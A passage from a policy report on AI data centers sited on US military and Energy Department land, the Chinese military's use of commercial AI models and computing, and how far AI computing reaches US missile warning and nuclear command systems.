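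| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | None announced | Applications closed in November 2025 | Reactor research |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Partnership including SoftBank | 10 GW data center, up to 10 GW of power | Groundbreaking in March 2026, leases unfinished in August | Closed enrichment plant, cleanup |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Conditional choice in March 2026 | Army combat units and training |
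| Dugway, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Conditional choice in March 2026 | Tests of chemical and biological defenses |
| Three Alaska bases | Open offer | About 4,700 acres | Air Force sought bids in April 2026 | Fighter aircraft, missile warning |
| Nine more Army bases | Open offer | Power plant required | Bids due January 18, 2027 | Troop bases, ammunition depots |

Portsmouth would be by far the largest. SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, spoke at the groundbreaking (Newsday, 2026), and the developers had already secured high-voltage equipment, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio*. At Paducah, the first part of the data center could open in 2028, but the gas plant would not run until 2032 at the earliest, so the campus would have to rely on the grid and its batteries until then.

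The plan for Savannah River is to start with natural gas and move to nuclear power. NNSA (2026) says that choosing Amentum, an engineering contractor, does not award a lease.

Data center plans at Oak Ridge and Idaho have moved more slowly. The Energy Department asked for proposals for two parcels at Oak Ridge in October 2025, received some, and then turned to Portsmouth and Paducah instead, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman said the department had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge. The department expected to announce its choice for Idaho by December 19, 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), but it doesn't appear to have done so. A year later, the department named Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee, but not Idaho, as possible hosts for new nuclear campuses (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen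 to host new nuclear campus*).

### Who uses the machines

The military importance of a data center on government land depends on the terms of the deal. At Paducah, the government is mainly a landlord. Brookfield will lease the land and run the campus, and in July 2026 it was still talking to commercial partners about who would use the space, according to WTOP's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). If the tenants do only commercial work, the armed forces would lose no computing in an attack. But Brookfield could later rent a hall to a company with defense contracts, and the campus would look the same from outside.

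Other tenants may reserve some capacity for the government. Holland & Knight notes that the Energy Department told applicants in Idaho they could offer it computing. In *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, the U.S. Army says that the data centers at Fort Bliss and Dugway will "enhance computational capability for the warfighter", but not how much computing it will get or for what. A lease might set aside a building that runs military models every day, or it might give the Army the right to buy computing later at a good price. Destroying the data center would shut down systems in use in the first case, but would have little immediate effect on the military in the second.

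A tenant can also reserve electricity for the base. Under the Army's 14-day rule, a power plant built for a company's data center would also serve as the base's emergency supply. If a rival attacked that plant to stop an AI project, the base could still draw on the public grid, but its commander would know the backup was gone and might wonder whether the rival would attack the grid next.

The government decides what runs on government-owned machines such as the El Capitan supercomputer, and companies mostly supply the equipment. These machines are publicly known to do government work, so an attacker could hardly claim to have mistaken one for a private company's.

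These categories can overlap, since a company that comes for the land could end up doing research for the government. When the U.S. Department of Energy offered the Oak Ridge land, it promised "more than a ground lease", with the chance of a partnership with the national laboratories (*U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*).

### What else would be nearby

Even a purely private data center can be close to a site that the nuclear arsenal depends on. Savannah River, for example, supplies tritium, a gas that increases the explosive force of nuclear warheads. About half of any tritium decays every twelve years, so the military has to keep replacing it. Interrupting the tritium supply, like interrupting the laboratories' computers, would weaken the arsenal only slowly.

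Clear Space Force Station in Alaska is more worrying because it has a nuclear early-warning radar. It is one of three bases where the Air Force has offered land for data centers, according to *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center Development in Alaska* (Jamison, 2026). Even if a company there served only civilian customers and never connected to a military network, a missile aimed at its servers would also be heading for the radar site. As with Lux and Y-12 at Oak Ridge, American officers could not tell whether the data center or the radar was the target.

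The Air Force has only asked for bids, and perhaps nobody will build at Clear. Biden's order told officials to favor sites where a data center would not "compromise a competing national security concern", and Trump's order makes leases on bases subject to "security and force protection considerations". Officials could cite either phrase to keep data centers away from warning radars, but neither order mentions the problem of building near them.

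### Far from cities, but on a base

Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large AI data centers in remote places to keep civilians out of the way if a rival attacks. They call this "city avoidance", after the Cold War practice of putting missile silos and command posts far from large populations.

Some of the bases fit this advice, such as Dugway in the Utah desert and Clear in the Alaskan interior. But Fort Bliss is next to El Paso, and Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, also in the Air Force's Alaska offer, is next to Anchorage. Bases also have their own populations. Paducah's developers expect 600 permanent jobs, while Fort Bragg, one of the nine bases in the Army's latest offer, has tens of thousands of soldiers. A strike that killed soldiers there would put a president under far more pressure to retaliate than one that wrecked a nearly empty server hall.

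The comparison with silos is also flawed because a missile silo is a military target wherever it stands, while a data center's status depends partly on its surroundings. Moving a silo away from a city changes only who gets hurt. A data center on private land is a company's property, but an attack on one on an Army base is an attack on a military installation, whatever the servers were doing, although lawyers would still consider their use. The advice to build in remote places doesn't require military land, but the military owns a good deal of the remote land on offer in the United States.

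Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government project to build superintelligence in a desert compound would alarm China, which could easily watch it by satellite and might attack it before it succeeded. The project would be threatening because of its purpose, which satellite images can't show, and a large private campus at Dugway might look much the same from above. They also say that even rumors of a state fortifying its data centers could frighten its rivals, and a rival might see a move onto bases as a first step toward fortification.

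There is still a reasonable case for putting data centers on bases. An attacker that bombed a company's building might hope that Washington would treat it as a commercial loss and respond with sanctions, but it could not hope for that after bombing an Army base like Fort Bliss. Building on bases makes the likely consequences of an attack clear in advance, which should deter governments with only a weak motive.

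But the attacker that MAIM describes fears for its survival, so it may accept the risk of nuclear retaliation, as Ukraine did when it hit Russia's bombers. If deterrence fails, the victim will find it harder to treat an attack on a base as limited. Building on bases therefore probably makes attacks less likely but more dangerous when they happen.

Building on a military base also exposes the data center to wars that have nothing to do with AI. In a war over Taiwan, China might strike the Alaskan air bases because of their fighters. If one of those bases also had a frontier training campus, the strike could destroy it by accident, and the United States could conclude that China had attacked it deliberately. A campus on private land would be much less likely to be hit.

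The closed enrichment plants at Paducah and Portsmouth look like a better compromise because they have the land and power lines without the troops, fighter jets or a warning radar. But both sites are contaminated. Paducah stores uranium waste and has a large plume of polluted groundwater, and the Energy Department expects the cleanup there to last until 2065. Even if an attack on one of these sites released no radiation, the press would probably first report it as the bombing of a nuclear site.

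## How far can China's military draw on commercial AI compute and models?

American officials have described parts of their military's dependence on commercial AI in court filings and published rules, but Chinese officials say much less. Most of what outsiders know comes from notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, posts online to find suppliers. The notices show that the PLA wants commercial AI models and buys AI systems from private companies. They also suggest that it mostly wants to run the models on its own machines, so an attack on a commercial data center might do it less immediate harm than China's official policy implies.

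### Civil-military fusion

That policy is civil-military fusion, which aims to make civilian technology, firms and infrastructure available to the armed forces. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) trace the policy's origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military-linked state companies to also make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion itself in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a pillar of his defense policy. Deng mainly wanted the defense industry to help the civilian economy, while Xi also wants the military to draw on civilian companies. Officials have used the term less in public lately, but McFaul and colleagues think the goals haven't changed.

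Much of the policy is procurement reform, which lowers the barriers that kept private companies out of defense work. Companies that register as military suppliers also get subsidies and prestige, and a small public contract can lead to larger ones that the PLA never advertises.

Several laws could also compel companies to help. The National Security Law of 2015 obliges companies and citizens to give security agencies and relevant military bodies the support they need, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires similar support for intelligence work. A 2010 defense mobilization law lets the government requisition civilian property once it has ordered a mobilization. The narrower Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to remove banned content, keep logs and report incidents, according to Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate*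 (2026).

These laws are better evidence of what the government could do in a war than of what any company does now. A Chinese data center with no military work today could have some a week after mobilization. That is partly true of American data centers too, since Hegseth threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to provide Claude. But Anthropic could refuse in public and sue, and it's hard to imagine a Chinese company doing either.

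### From a private firm to the PLA

A private company's AI usually reaches a Chinese military unit in a few steps:

1. The unit posts a request for proposals on the PLA's procurement platform.
2. Companies bid, and the PLA publishes an award notice naming the winner and its closest competitors.
3. The winner delivers the system. It is often an integrator, which combines a model that another company trained with hardware and software of its own.
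4. If the unit is satisfied, the winner may get further work through private invitations.

McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, and checked some of the model's labels by hand. The notices covered technologies ranging from language models to robots and virtual reality. The researchers found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Of those, 243 reported no state ownership. These "nontraditional vendors" won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did.

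The state-owned companies won much larger contracts, averaging about $747,000 against $170,000 for the nontraditional vendors. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state defense conglomerate, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company. The only nontraditional vendor with at least 20 contracts was iFlytek Digital, whose work included a speech translation system and a "decision-support system". iFlytek, a well-known speech recognition company, reportedly sold its stake in iFlytek Digital in 2021 to buyers who included iFlytek executives. Foreign analysts would struggle to tell whether iFlytek itself still works for the army.

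The notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years. That is not much for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year. By comparison, one Pentagon order of Amazon cloud services for the Missile Defense Agency came to $398 million. The PLA presumably buys most of its important AI through classified channels, which the study could not cover.

### DeepSeek on military machines

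DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download and run them. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA notices over six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The platform that carries these notices posts about 25,000 a day, so they are a tiny share of the PLA's buying. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (2025), Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that called for DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen, the model made by the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba.

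In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite requests they collected. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions. In August, another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Others asked for help with propaganda and with commanding groups of unmanned vehicles.

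Most of the requests for AI chips were for hardware that the PLA would install on its own premises. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about two servers, for research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. PLA buyers seem to have kept seeking American chips despite export controls. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that WireScreen, a company that tracks Chinese business records, found 540 PLA requests for specific AI chips between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800.

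The PLA also buys Chinese hardware. One of the largest winners of DeepSeek-related contracts, a private company called 100 Trust, builds its servers mainly around Huawei processors and AI chips. Cheung, of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, says the PLA is shifting towards Huawei. Reuters found military demand for Huawei's chips but could not confirm the shift (Taipei Times, 2025).

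If this pattern holds for classified systems too, an attack on DeepSeek's training machines would leave the military copies running, just as an attack on Anthropic's would have left the Pentagon with Claude. China's army would depend on DeepSeek even less than the Pentagon depends on Anthropic, because it can download the weights without the company's help. The army would still lose DeepSeek's later improvements, and McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models.

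A few requests were for outside computing. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. If "core" means an ordinary processor core, that is about 1,100 cores running for a year, a small share of a large supercomputer. But the unit wanted time on someone else's cluster, which might also have had civilian users. Of the requests McFaul and Bresnick describe, this one comes closest to a shared site.

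None of these documents show that the systems worked. Cheung and Lau quote military researchers who are enthusiastic about DeepSeek and others who aren't. Experts at an army artillery academy judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones and warned that its V3 model sometimes produced unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

### The accusations against DeepSeek and Alibaba

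In June 2025 an American official claimed that DeepSeek itself helps China's military and had evaded export controls (Reuters' *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says* (2025)). The tenders support only the weaker claim that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models, since a unit can ask an integrator to install a published model without the developer knowing. DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters later asked about military use, so it remains unclear whether the company itself helps the military.

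American lawmakers pushed the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its list of Chinese military companies, apparently without success, according to The Wire China. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added 65 companies and subsidiaries to the list, including Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and removed ten, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). An earlier version, published in February and then withdrawn, had also named Alibaba. Listed companies can't get Pentagon contracts, but being listed carries no formal sanctions.

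The Pentagon said it listed Alibaba because the company was "indirectly affiliated" with the body that supervises China's state-owned enterprises, and because its ties to the industry ministry made it a contributor to civil-military fusion. Alibaba sued on June 23, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), and the Pentagon had to give the court the evidence behind its decision.

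Global Voices describes the evidence about Alibaba as mostly news reports. These cover a satellite-positioning venture with the state arms maker Norinco, in which Alibaba gave up its 50 percent share in 2018; data centers built with the state-owned carrier China Mobile; and Alibaba's seat on a government committee that sets AI standards. More recently, Alibaba formed a joint venture with a state nuclear company to build a power plant in Ningbo, but the plant would supply electricity to data centers and has no evident connection to weapons.

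These ties to the Chinese state are real, but as Global Voices describes them, they do not include any military workloads running on Alibaba servers. A company could have all of these ties without selling computing to the PLA.

Alibaba says that the listing has "no basis in fact or law", that nobody on its board has a military affiliation, and that it builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing, "not weapons, defense, or intelligence" (Daily Sabah, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, 2026). It also argues that obeying Chinese law proves nothing, since American companies in China have to obey it too. That's a fair point, but the PLA may be using Alibaba's model even if the company's statement is entirely true, because the laboratory that wanted to use Qwen could have downloaded it.

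Alibaba's lawsuit is unlikely to resolve the factual question. Courts defer heavily to the government on national security, and one upheld the Pentagon's listing of the drone maker DJI, according to the law firm White & Case. A preliminary ruling on October 26, 2026, let Alibaba share lobbyists with Pentagon contractors but left it on the list (The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*).

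An American official told a court that the US military needed xAI's data centers. But the claims that Chinese companies are connected to China's military come from Washington, and the companies deny them or don't reply.

### The national computing network

China is also connecting its data centers so that customers can use spare capacity anywhere in the country. In May 2025 the industry ministry announced a plan to link computing resources nationwide, regardless of who owns them or what technology they use (Gong 2025, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*). By that August ten provinces had joined the national platform, which had more than 1,000 registered business users and over 100 suppliers (Yicai Global, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). All 31 provincial-level regions are due to join by 2028.

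Software on the network assigns jobs according to urgency, budget and the type of chip they need. An official quoted by China Daily (2026) compares it to a highway on which remote surgery gets the ambulance lane while large-model training can wait. In wartime, a government could presumably use the same software to put military jobs first.

Public sources don't show that the PLA uses the network today. Six civilian bodies, including MIIT, the education and health ministries, and the central bank, issued the 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (CSET translation). Some outside analysts expect military use anyway. Strider (2025), a commercial intelligence company, links the more than 250 AI data centers China has built or planned to military-civil fusion. ICDS (2025), an Estonian think tank, expects that China's plan to move computing to its western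 regions will help the PLA develop AI. Both are forecasts, and neither identifies a military user of a shared cluster.

The better evidence of sharing comes from C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, which found that China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary runs at least four data centers and also serves bodies designated as military or intelligence agencies. This establishes a shared provider, but not whether the military customers use those data centers or only buy phone lines and internet access.

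A finished network would make the question harder to answer, because a job's location would depend on which machines were free at the time. An attacker could destroy a building that ran military work the day before and find that the work had already moved. That would reassure China's commanders, as long as the scheduling software survived.

### Mixed missiles and early warning

China's nuclear forces are unusually entangled with its conventional ones. The PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has both nuclear and conventional weapons. Its DF-26 missile, which can reach the American base on Guam, can carry either type of warhead, and the Pentagon says that crews can swap them quickly. An American commander trying to protect Guam in a conventional war would have strong reason to hit DF-26 launchers, but doing so might destroy part of China's nuclear force.

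China is also building up its early-warning system. It has put infrared satellites in high orbit to detect launches and has built large ground-based radars. In 2019 Vladimir Putin said that Russia was helping with the system. The Pentagon has reported that the satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three or four minutes. Scholars disagree about how much danger this buildup adds in a conventional war.

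Public evidence does not connect commercial AI computing to either the missiles or the warning system. The best source, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), reviews more than 9,000 unclassified PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 and finds none for major weapons systems. The requests it describes that mention "early warning" concern disease outbreaks and personnel who visit risky websites. But the Rocket Force is unlikely to advertise for help with its nuclear missiles on a public website, so the absence of such requests is weak evidence that no connection exists.

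The nearest thing to a link is that some suppliers work on both AI and missiles or radars. CETC, the state-owned company with the most AI contracts in the CSET study, also makes military radars. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, another leading winner of AI contracts, is a major missile producer and has bought AI hardware from 100 Trust, which builds Huawei-based servers. But the AI contracts that McFaul and colleagues describe for these companies are mostly for drones, simulation and data processing, and a conglomerate with hundreds of subsidiaries can easily keep those separate from its nuclear work.

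Probasco and colleagues also describe requests for AI that would predict political events from news and social media and support strategic decisions. Such a system could influence what Chinese leaders believed about an attacker's intentions, though it would have no role in detecting a launch. If it ran in a commercial data center, a strike there would remove one of the leaders' sources of advice just as they were trying to judge the strike.

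The PLA has also made many requests for AI that would help find submarines, probably mainly for a war over Taiwan, in which American attack submarines would be a serious threat. But the United States also keeps nuclear missiles on submarines and relies on those submarines staying hidden. If American officials feared a breakthrough, they would have a reason to attack Chinese AI to protect their own nuclear forces, even if Chinese AI had no part in China's.

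Geography may matter more than any of these. The government is steering data centers to the west, including Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheaper, and two of China's three new missile silo fields are in those two regions. A missile flying toward a data center in Gansu could look for much of its flight like one heading for the silos, and Chinese officers with a few minutes of warning would have to guess which was the target. The main computing clusters appear to be hundreds of kilometers from the silos, so the risk is lower than at Oak Ridge, where a science computer and a warhead plant are on the same reservation.

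### What a foreign planner could know

A foreign planner could learn from public sources and satellite images where China's largest data centers are, which companies own them, which models the PLA has asked for and who won many of its smaller contracts. Some of this information is disappearing. The PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues read are no longer online.

The planner could not learn from these sources which PLA jobs run in which building, whether the systems in the tenders entered service, or what the classified contracts cover. The Pentagon's published rules on when military and civilian work can share a server at least allow an educated guess about US systems, but China doesn't seem to have published anything comparable for the PLA.

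Military-civil fusion makes it easy to fill these gaps with assumptions. A planner who relied on the policy alone could treat every large Chinese data center as a military one, and the Pentagon has already put Alibaba on a list of military companies. Another planner could accept Alibaba's account and treat its data centers as civilian. The policy can't show whether the PLA uses a particular data center, because it only describes what the PLA may use.

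Beijing would know more, but perhaps not quickly, because individual PLA units post their own requests, some for only a few servers or some time on a cluster. After a strike on a commercial data center, the high command might have to ask its units whether any had been using it.

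## Does AI computing reach missile warning and nuclear command?

An attack on AI computing would alarm nuclear commanders most if it stopped systems that warn of missiles or carry launch orders. In the United States, the clearest public example of commercial computing near those functions is an air defense system that runs in Amazon's cloud and uses AI to help officers watch for hostile aircraft. The systems that warn of ballistic missiles and carry launch orders are much more isolated. Officials want more AI in them, and some also want them to use commercial networks, but there is little sign that either kind of system depends on a commercial data center today.

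### From a launch to the president

American officers may have less than half an hour to notice an incoming missile, decide whether it is real and reach the president. The warning passes through several steps:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the launch. The main ones are the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS.
2. Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later and track it.
3. Computers check the signals against set thresholds and raise an alert. In the American system, they do so only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*.
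4. A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the data, so that officers can judge whether someone is attacking North America, American forces or allies.
5. Senior officers hold a series of emergency conference calls. The first assesses the warning, the next brings in the president if the attack looks real, and the last oversees any orders.
6. The president decides, and the Pentagon's command center sends the orders.

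Specialists call the two-sensor rule "dual phenomenology". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's definition, which requires "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Sunlight glinting off a cloud might cause a false alarm on an infrared satellite but wouldn't appear on a radar, and a faulty radar wouldn't produce heat for the satellite to detect.

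Two false alarms showed why the rule matters. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a computer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent, and its screens showed a Soviet missile attack. The conference calls that followed never got past the first stage. In 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that both incidents pushed nuclear forces to a higher alert, and that the Pentagon afterwards issued guidance on using two kinds of sensor.

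Both faults were in the computers that handled the warnings, while the satellites and radars worked properly. An AI program could bring back this weakness if it merged the satellite and radar data before any officer saw them. A fault in that program, or a hacker with access to it, could make the satellites and radars seem to agree when they didn't.

A more basic limit of the rule is that it only confirms that a missile exists. If an enemy fired a conventional ballistic missile at a data center, the satellites and radars would both report it correctly but could not show what kind of warhead it carried. But the strike would leave the satellites and radars working, so officers could still check whether more missiles were coming.

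### Where AI comes in

The warning system has used computers since the 1950s, when a network called SAGE processed radar data to track Soviet bombers. Much of what people now call AI in nuclear command continues this older automation, using programs that each do one narrow task. The table separates what is in use from what has only been proposed.

| Step | AI or automation | Where the computing is | Strength of the evidence |
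|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a missile | Automatic processing of satellite and radar signals; AI to track missiles among clutter | Military sites | Automation in service, AI in experiments |
| Judging whether it is an attack | Automatic assessment; AI to combine sensor data | Military command centers | Automation in service, AI proposed |
| Watching for aircraft and cruise missiles | AI that suggests responses | Amazon's cloud, at the secret level | In service |
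| Choosing targets for war plans | Machine learning that sorts satellite images | Classified networks | In service |
| Shooting down missiles from space | Software that tracks missiles and assigns interceptors | Unclear | In development |
| Advising the president | Interactive guides to the options | Probably command centers and aircraft | Proposed |
| Sending orders | AI that reroutes messages around damage | Military networks | Proposed |
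| Ordering a launch | AI acting alone | Nowhere known | Feared, and rejected by the United States and China |

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, gives the most careful account of the warning steps in a background paper for a February 2026 meeting of experts. The paper appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Long says that the processing of infrared and radar data is already highly automated. AI could speed it up by comparing a new detection with records of earlier launches, or by adding intelligence about how ready an enemy's forces are. He thinks the added risk of a false alarm is modest. Others at the meeting were more worried about using AI to combine early-warning data, and warned that faster systems could leave less time for diplomacy.

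Long also gives the best example of AI that already supports nuclear forces. The agency that analyzes American satellite images uses machine learning for much of the initial sorting, and much nuclear and conventional targeting relies on those images. Losing that software would slow planners, perhaps badly in a long war, but it wouldn't affect the United States' ability to detect or respond to an attack.

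Saltini and colleagues go further and think it "highly likely" that the military is already integrating cutting-edge AI into NC3. Much of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have no part in warning or launch orders. They acknowledge that they had to infer much of the rest because so many details are secret. They may be right, but partnerships with the laboratories are weak evidence of AI use in the warning system.

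There is some evidence that the central warning computers are changing slowly. In June 2026 the military was still asking companies for ideas on modernizing the command system at Cheyenne Mountain, the Colorado bunker built to protect NORAD's warning staff (DeCesare, 2026, *7 Air Force Contract Opportunities GovCons Should Watch in 2026*). It is therefore unlikely to have already moved missile warning into a commercial cloud.

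### Air defense in Amazon's cloud

At NORAD's regional centers, American and Canadian officers watch the airspace around the continent and direct fighters towards suspicious aircraft. They have already moved to new software, Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), which replaces the older Battle Control System-Fixed, according to the Pentagon's weapons testing office, DOT&E.

CBC2 collects radar data from across the United States and Canada and puts it on one screen. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *ABMS moves forward on cloud-based C2* reports more than 750 radar feeds, while SAIC's *Air Force Cloud-Based Command and Control Takes Flight* reports more than 800. The higher number may be more recent. SAIC is the contractor that put the system together. DefenseScoop (2024) confirms its role and says that several other companies also have contracts.

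The software suggests what to do about an aircraft, and an officer can send the chosen order electronically. SAIC claims that this cut the time from spotting a threat to acting on it by 85 percent. The company's account implies a drop from about six and a half minutes to about one. This is a contractor's figure for its own product, and it probably describes favorable conditions.

The U.S. Air Force says that CBC2 uses AI and machine learning and was first used at a center in Rome, New York. NORAD describes its introduction in Canada, and the Western Air Defense Sector's *WADS rolls out new cloud-based command and control system* reports its arrival at another American center. These accounts seem to describe programs much smaller than a frontier model, which isn't needed to merge radar tracks and rank possible responses.

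Amazon's part is better documented. SAIC says it built a new secret-level data environment for CBC2 in Amazon Web Services, open to Canadian users. The company used Cloud One, the Air Force's shared cloud platform, whose existing security approval saved time and money.

A commercial company's cloud already supports a part of North America's defense that has some connection to nuclear warning. NORAD has to warn of bombers and cruise missiles as well as ballistic missiles, and Russian bombers can carry nuclear cruise missiles. If an enemy destroyed the machines running CBC2, officers could lose their combined picture of the sky when they most needed to know whether bombers were coming.

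They would still have other ways to find out. The radars would keep working, and the centers might be able to return to their older system or pass reports by telephone. SAIC also describes 16 "hybrid cloud environments", which usually means some of the machines are on the customer's premises, so one strike might not stop everything. Bombers take hours to reach North America from Russia, although a cruise missile fired from just off the coast would arrive much sooner. The satellites and missile warning radars would still show whether ballistic missiles were coming.

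An attacker trying to slow down AI would also be unlikely to hit CBC2 by accident, because secret work has to run in a building approved for it. That could happen only if the building were close to a training site or depended on the same power supply, and there is no public evidence of either. CBC2 therefore shows that missile warning can depend on a company that also sells AI, but not that it depends on the machines that train frontier AI.

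Software creates a less visible connection. In June 2026 the Air Force chose SciTec to supply CBC2's software for merging data, according to Firefly Aerospace's *Firefly Subsidiary SciTec Awarded U.S. Air Force Contract Option* (2026). Firefly Aerospace, which owns SciTec, says the military also uses SciTec's software for missile warning. If the two products share code, a hacker who found a flaw in one might be able to use it against the other, even though they run in different places.

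Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported in late November that intruders had broken into Cloud One, a breach that could expose tactical, personnel and logistics data. It is unclear whether they got near CBC2. Even if an intruder only wanted personnel files, NORAD officers would have to check that nobody had altered the data they were seeing, and they might not have time to do so properly during a crisis.

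### One set of satellites for two jobs

The next large change to American missile warning is in space. The military has relied on a few big, expensive satellites, which a former head of US Strategic Command called "big, fat, juicy targets". It is now adding many smaller ones in lower orbits, including a "tracking layer" from the Space Development Agency, a Pentagon office that buys satellites in large numbers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 budget request included $3.5 billion for space-based missile warning and tracking, and assumed another $9.4 billion from a separate law.

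The tracking satellites are also meant to guide missile defenses. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a nationwide missile shield, now known as Golden Dome. His order called for interceptors in space and faster deployment of satellites that track ballistic and hypersonic missiles. In May 2025 he put the cost at about $175 billion. Much of the design is secret.

Golden Dome needs automation more than missile warning does. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so a space-based interceptor meant to hit it during that time has to launch almost immediately. Software would have to recognize the missile, predict its path and choose an interceptor, with little time for anyone to check its work.

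One sensor layer would then have two jobs, and an enemy could have a reason to attack it that is unrelated to nuclear war. In a war over Taiwan, for example, China might attack the tracking satellites to get its conventional missiles through, which could lead to the misinterpreted warning that Acton describes. Golden Dome would increase this danger because Russia and China see the shield as a threat to their nuclear deterrents and would have more reason to attack its sensors early.

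On the other hand, many satellites are harder to blind than a few. Destroying five of several hundred would barely affect American warning, whereas losing even one of the older satellites could leave a gap. If the new satellites work as planned, they could make a small attack in space much less frightening.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in July 2024 that the Space Development Agency did not plan to harden its satellites against a nuclear explosion in space. Atlantic Council analysts quoted in the article estimate that such an explosion could disable most unhardened satellites in low orbit within weeks to months.

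The new satellites also depend more on computing, because when dozens of them detect the same missile from different angles, a program on the ground or in orbit has to merge their data into one track. As the satellites become harder to destroy, the ground computers that combine their data become more attractive targets. An attack on a commercial data center would not affect those computers if they are in a hardened military center. But if the Pentagon rents the computing from a cloud company, as it does for air defense, a strike on that company's classified site could weaken missile defense and missile warning at the same time.

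For now, the older SBIRS satellites limit this risk. They have a special certification for nuclear command, which involves proving that a system will work exactly as intended even during an attack. The new tracking satellites don't have it, and Hays says nobody has settled how much weight officers should give the data from these satellites. An SBIRS detection alone might be enough to wake the president. If officers treat the newer satellites as a supplement, losing them or the cloud they rely on would leave the certified warning system in place. The danger would grow if the Pentagon retired the older satellites before settling how much weight to give the new satellites' data.

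### What commanders want and what the rules forbid

US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, has said publicly that it wants AI. Its commander at the time, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He asked for data scientists and advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification. He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that the military had not yet adopted AI there on any scale.

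Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. Air Force generals responsible for nuclear weapons have been more cautious than those planning conventional operations. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said in a 2024 interview that there would be "a lot less automation" in nuclear command than in the conventional networks.

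Official limits on AI mostly concern the launch decision. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The defense authorization act for 2025 says that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision. The provision is a statement of policy, according to the Congressional Research Service, and it doesn't ban AI from warning systems.

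These rules leave the military a lot of room. An AI system could analyze every sensor reading and draft every option with a human still in the loop. The 2022 promise covers "informing" the president, so someone should check the AI's work, but it sets no minimum for how long the check must take or how much the person must understand. Long describes how a digital version of the president's binder of nuclear options could become an adviser through small steps that might each seem reasonable, first making the same pages easier to search and later recommending a course of action.

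The rules also don't address where the computing should be done. A president could keep complete control of the decision while relying on information from a rented data center, and the entanglement argument is about that dependence.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short statement has no means of verification and leaves the United States and China free to use AI in warning and planning. It slightly reduces the worry about an automatic launch, but it would not reassure a leader who had just lost part of a warning system.

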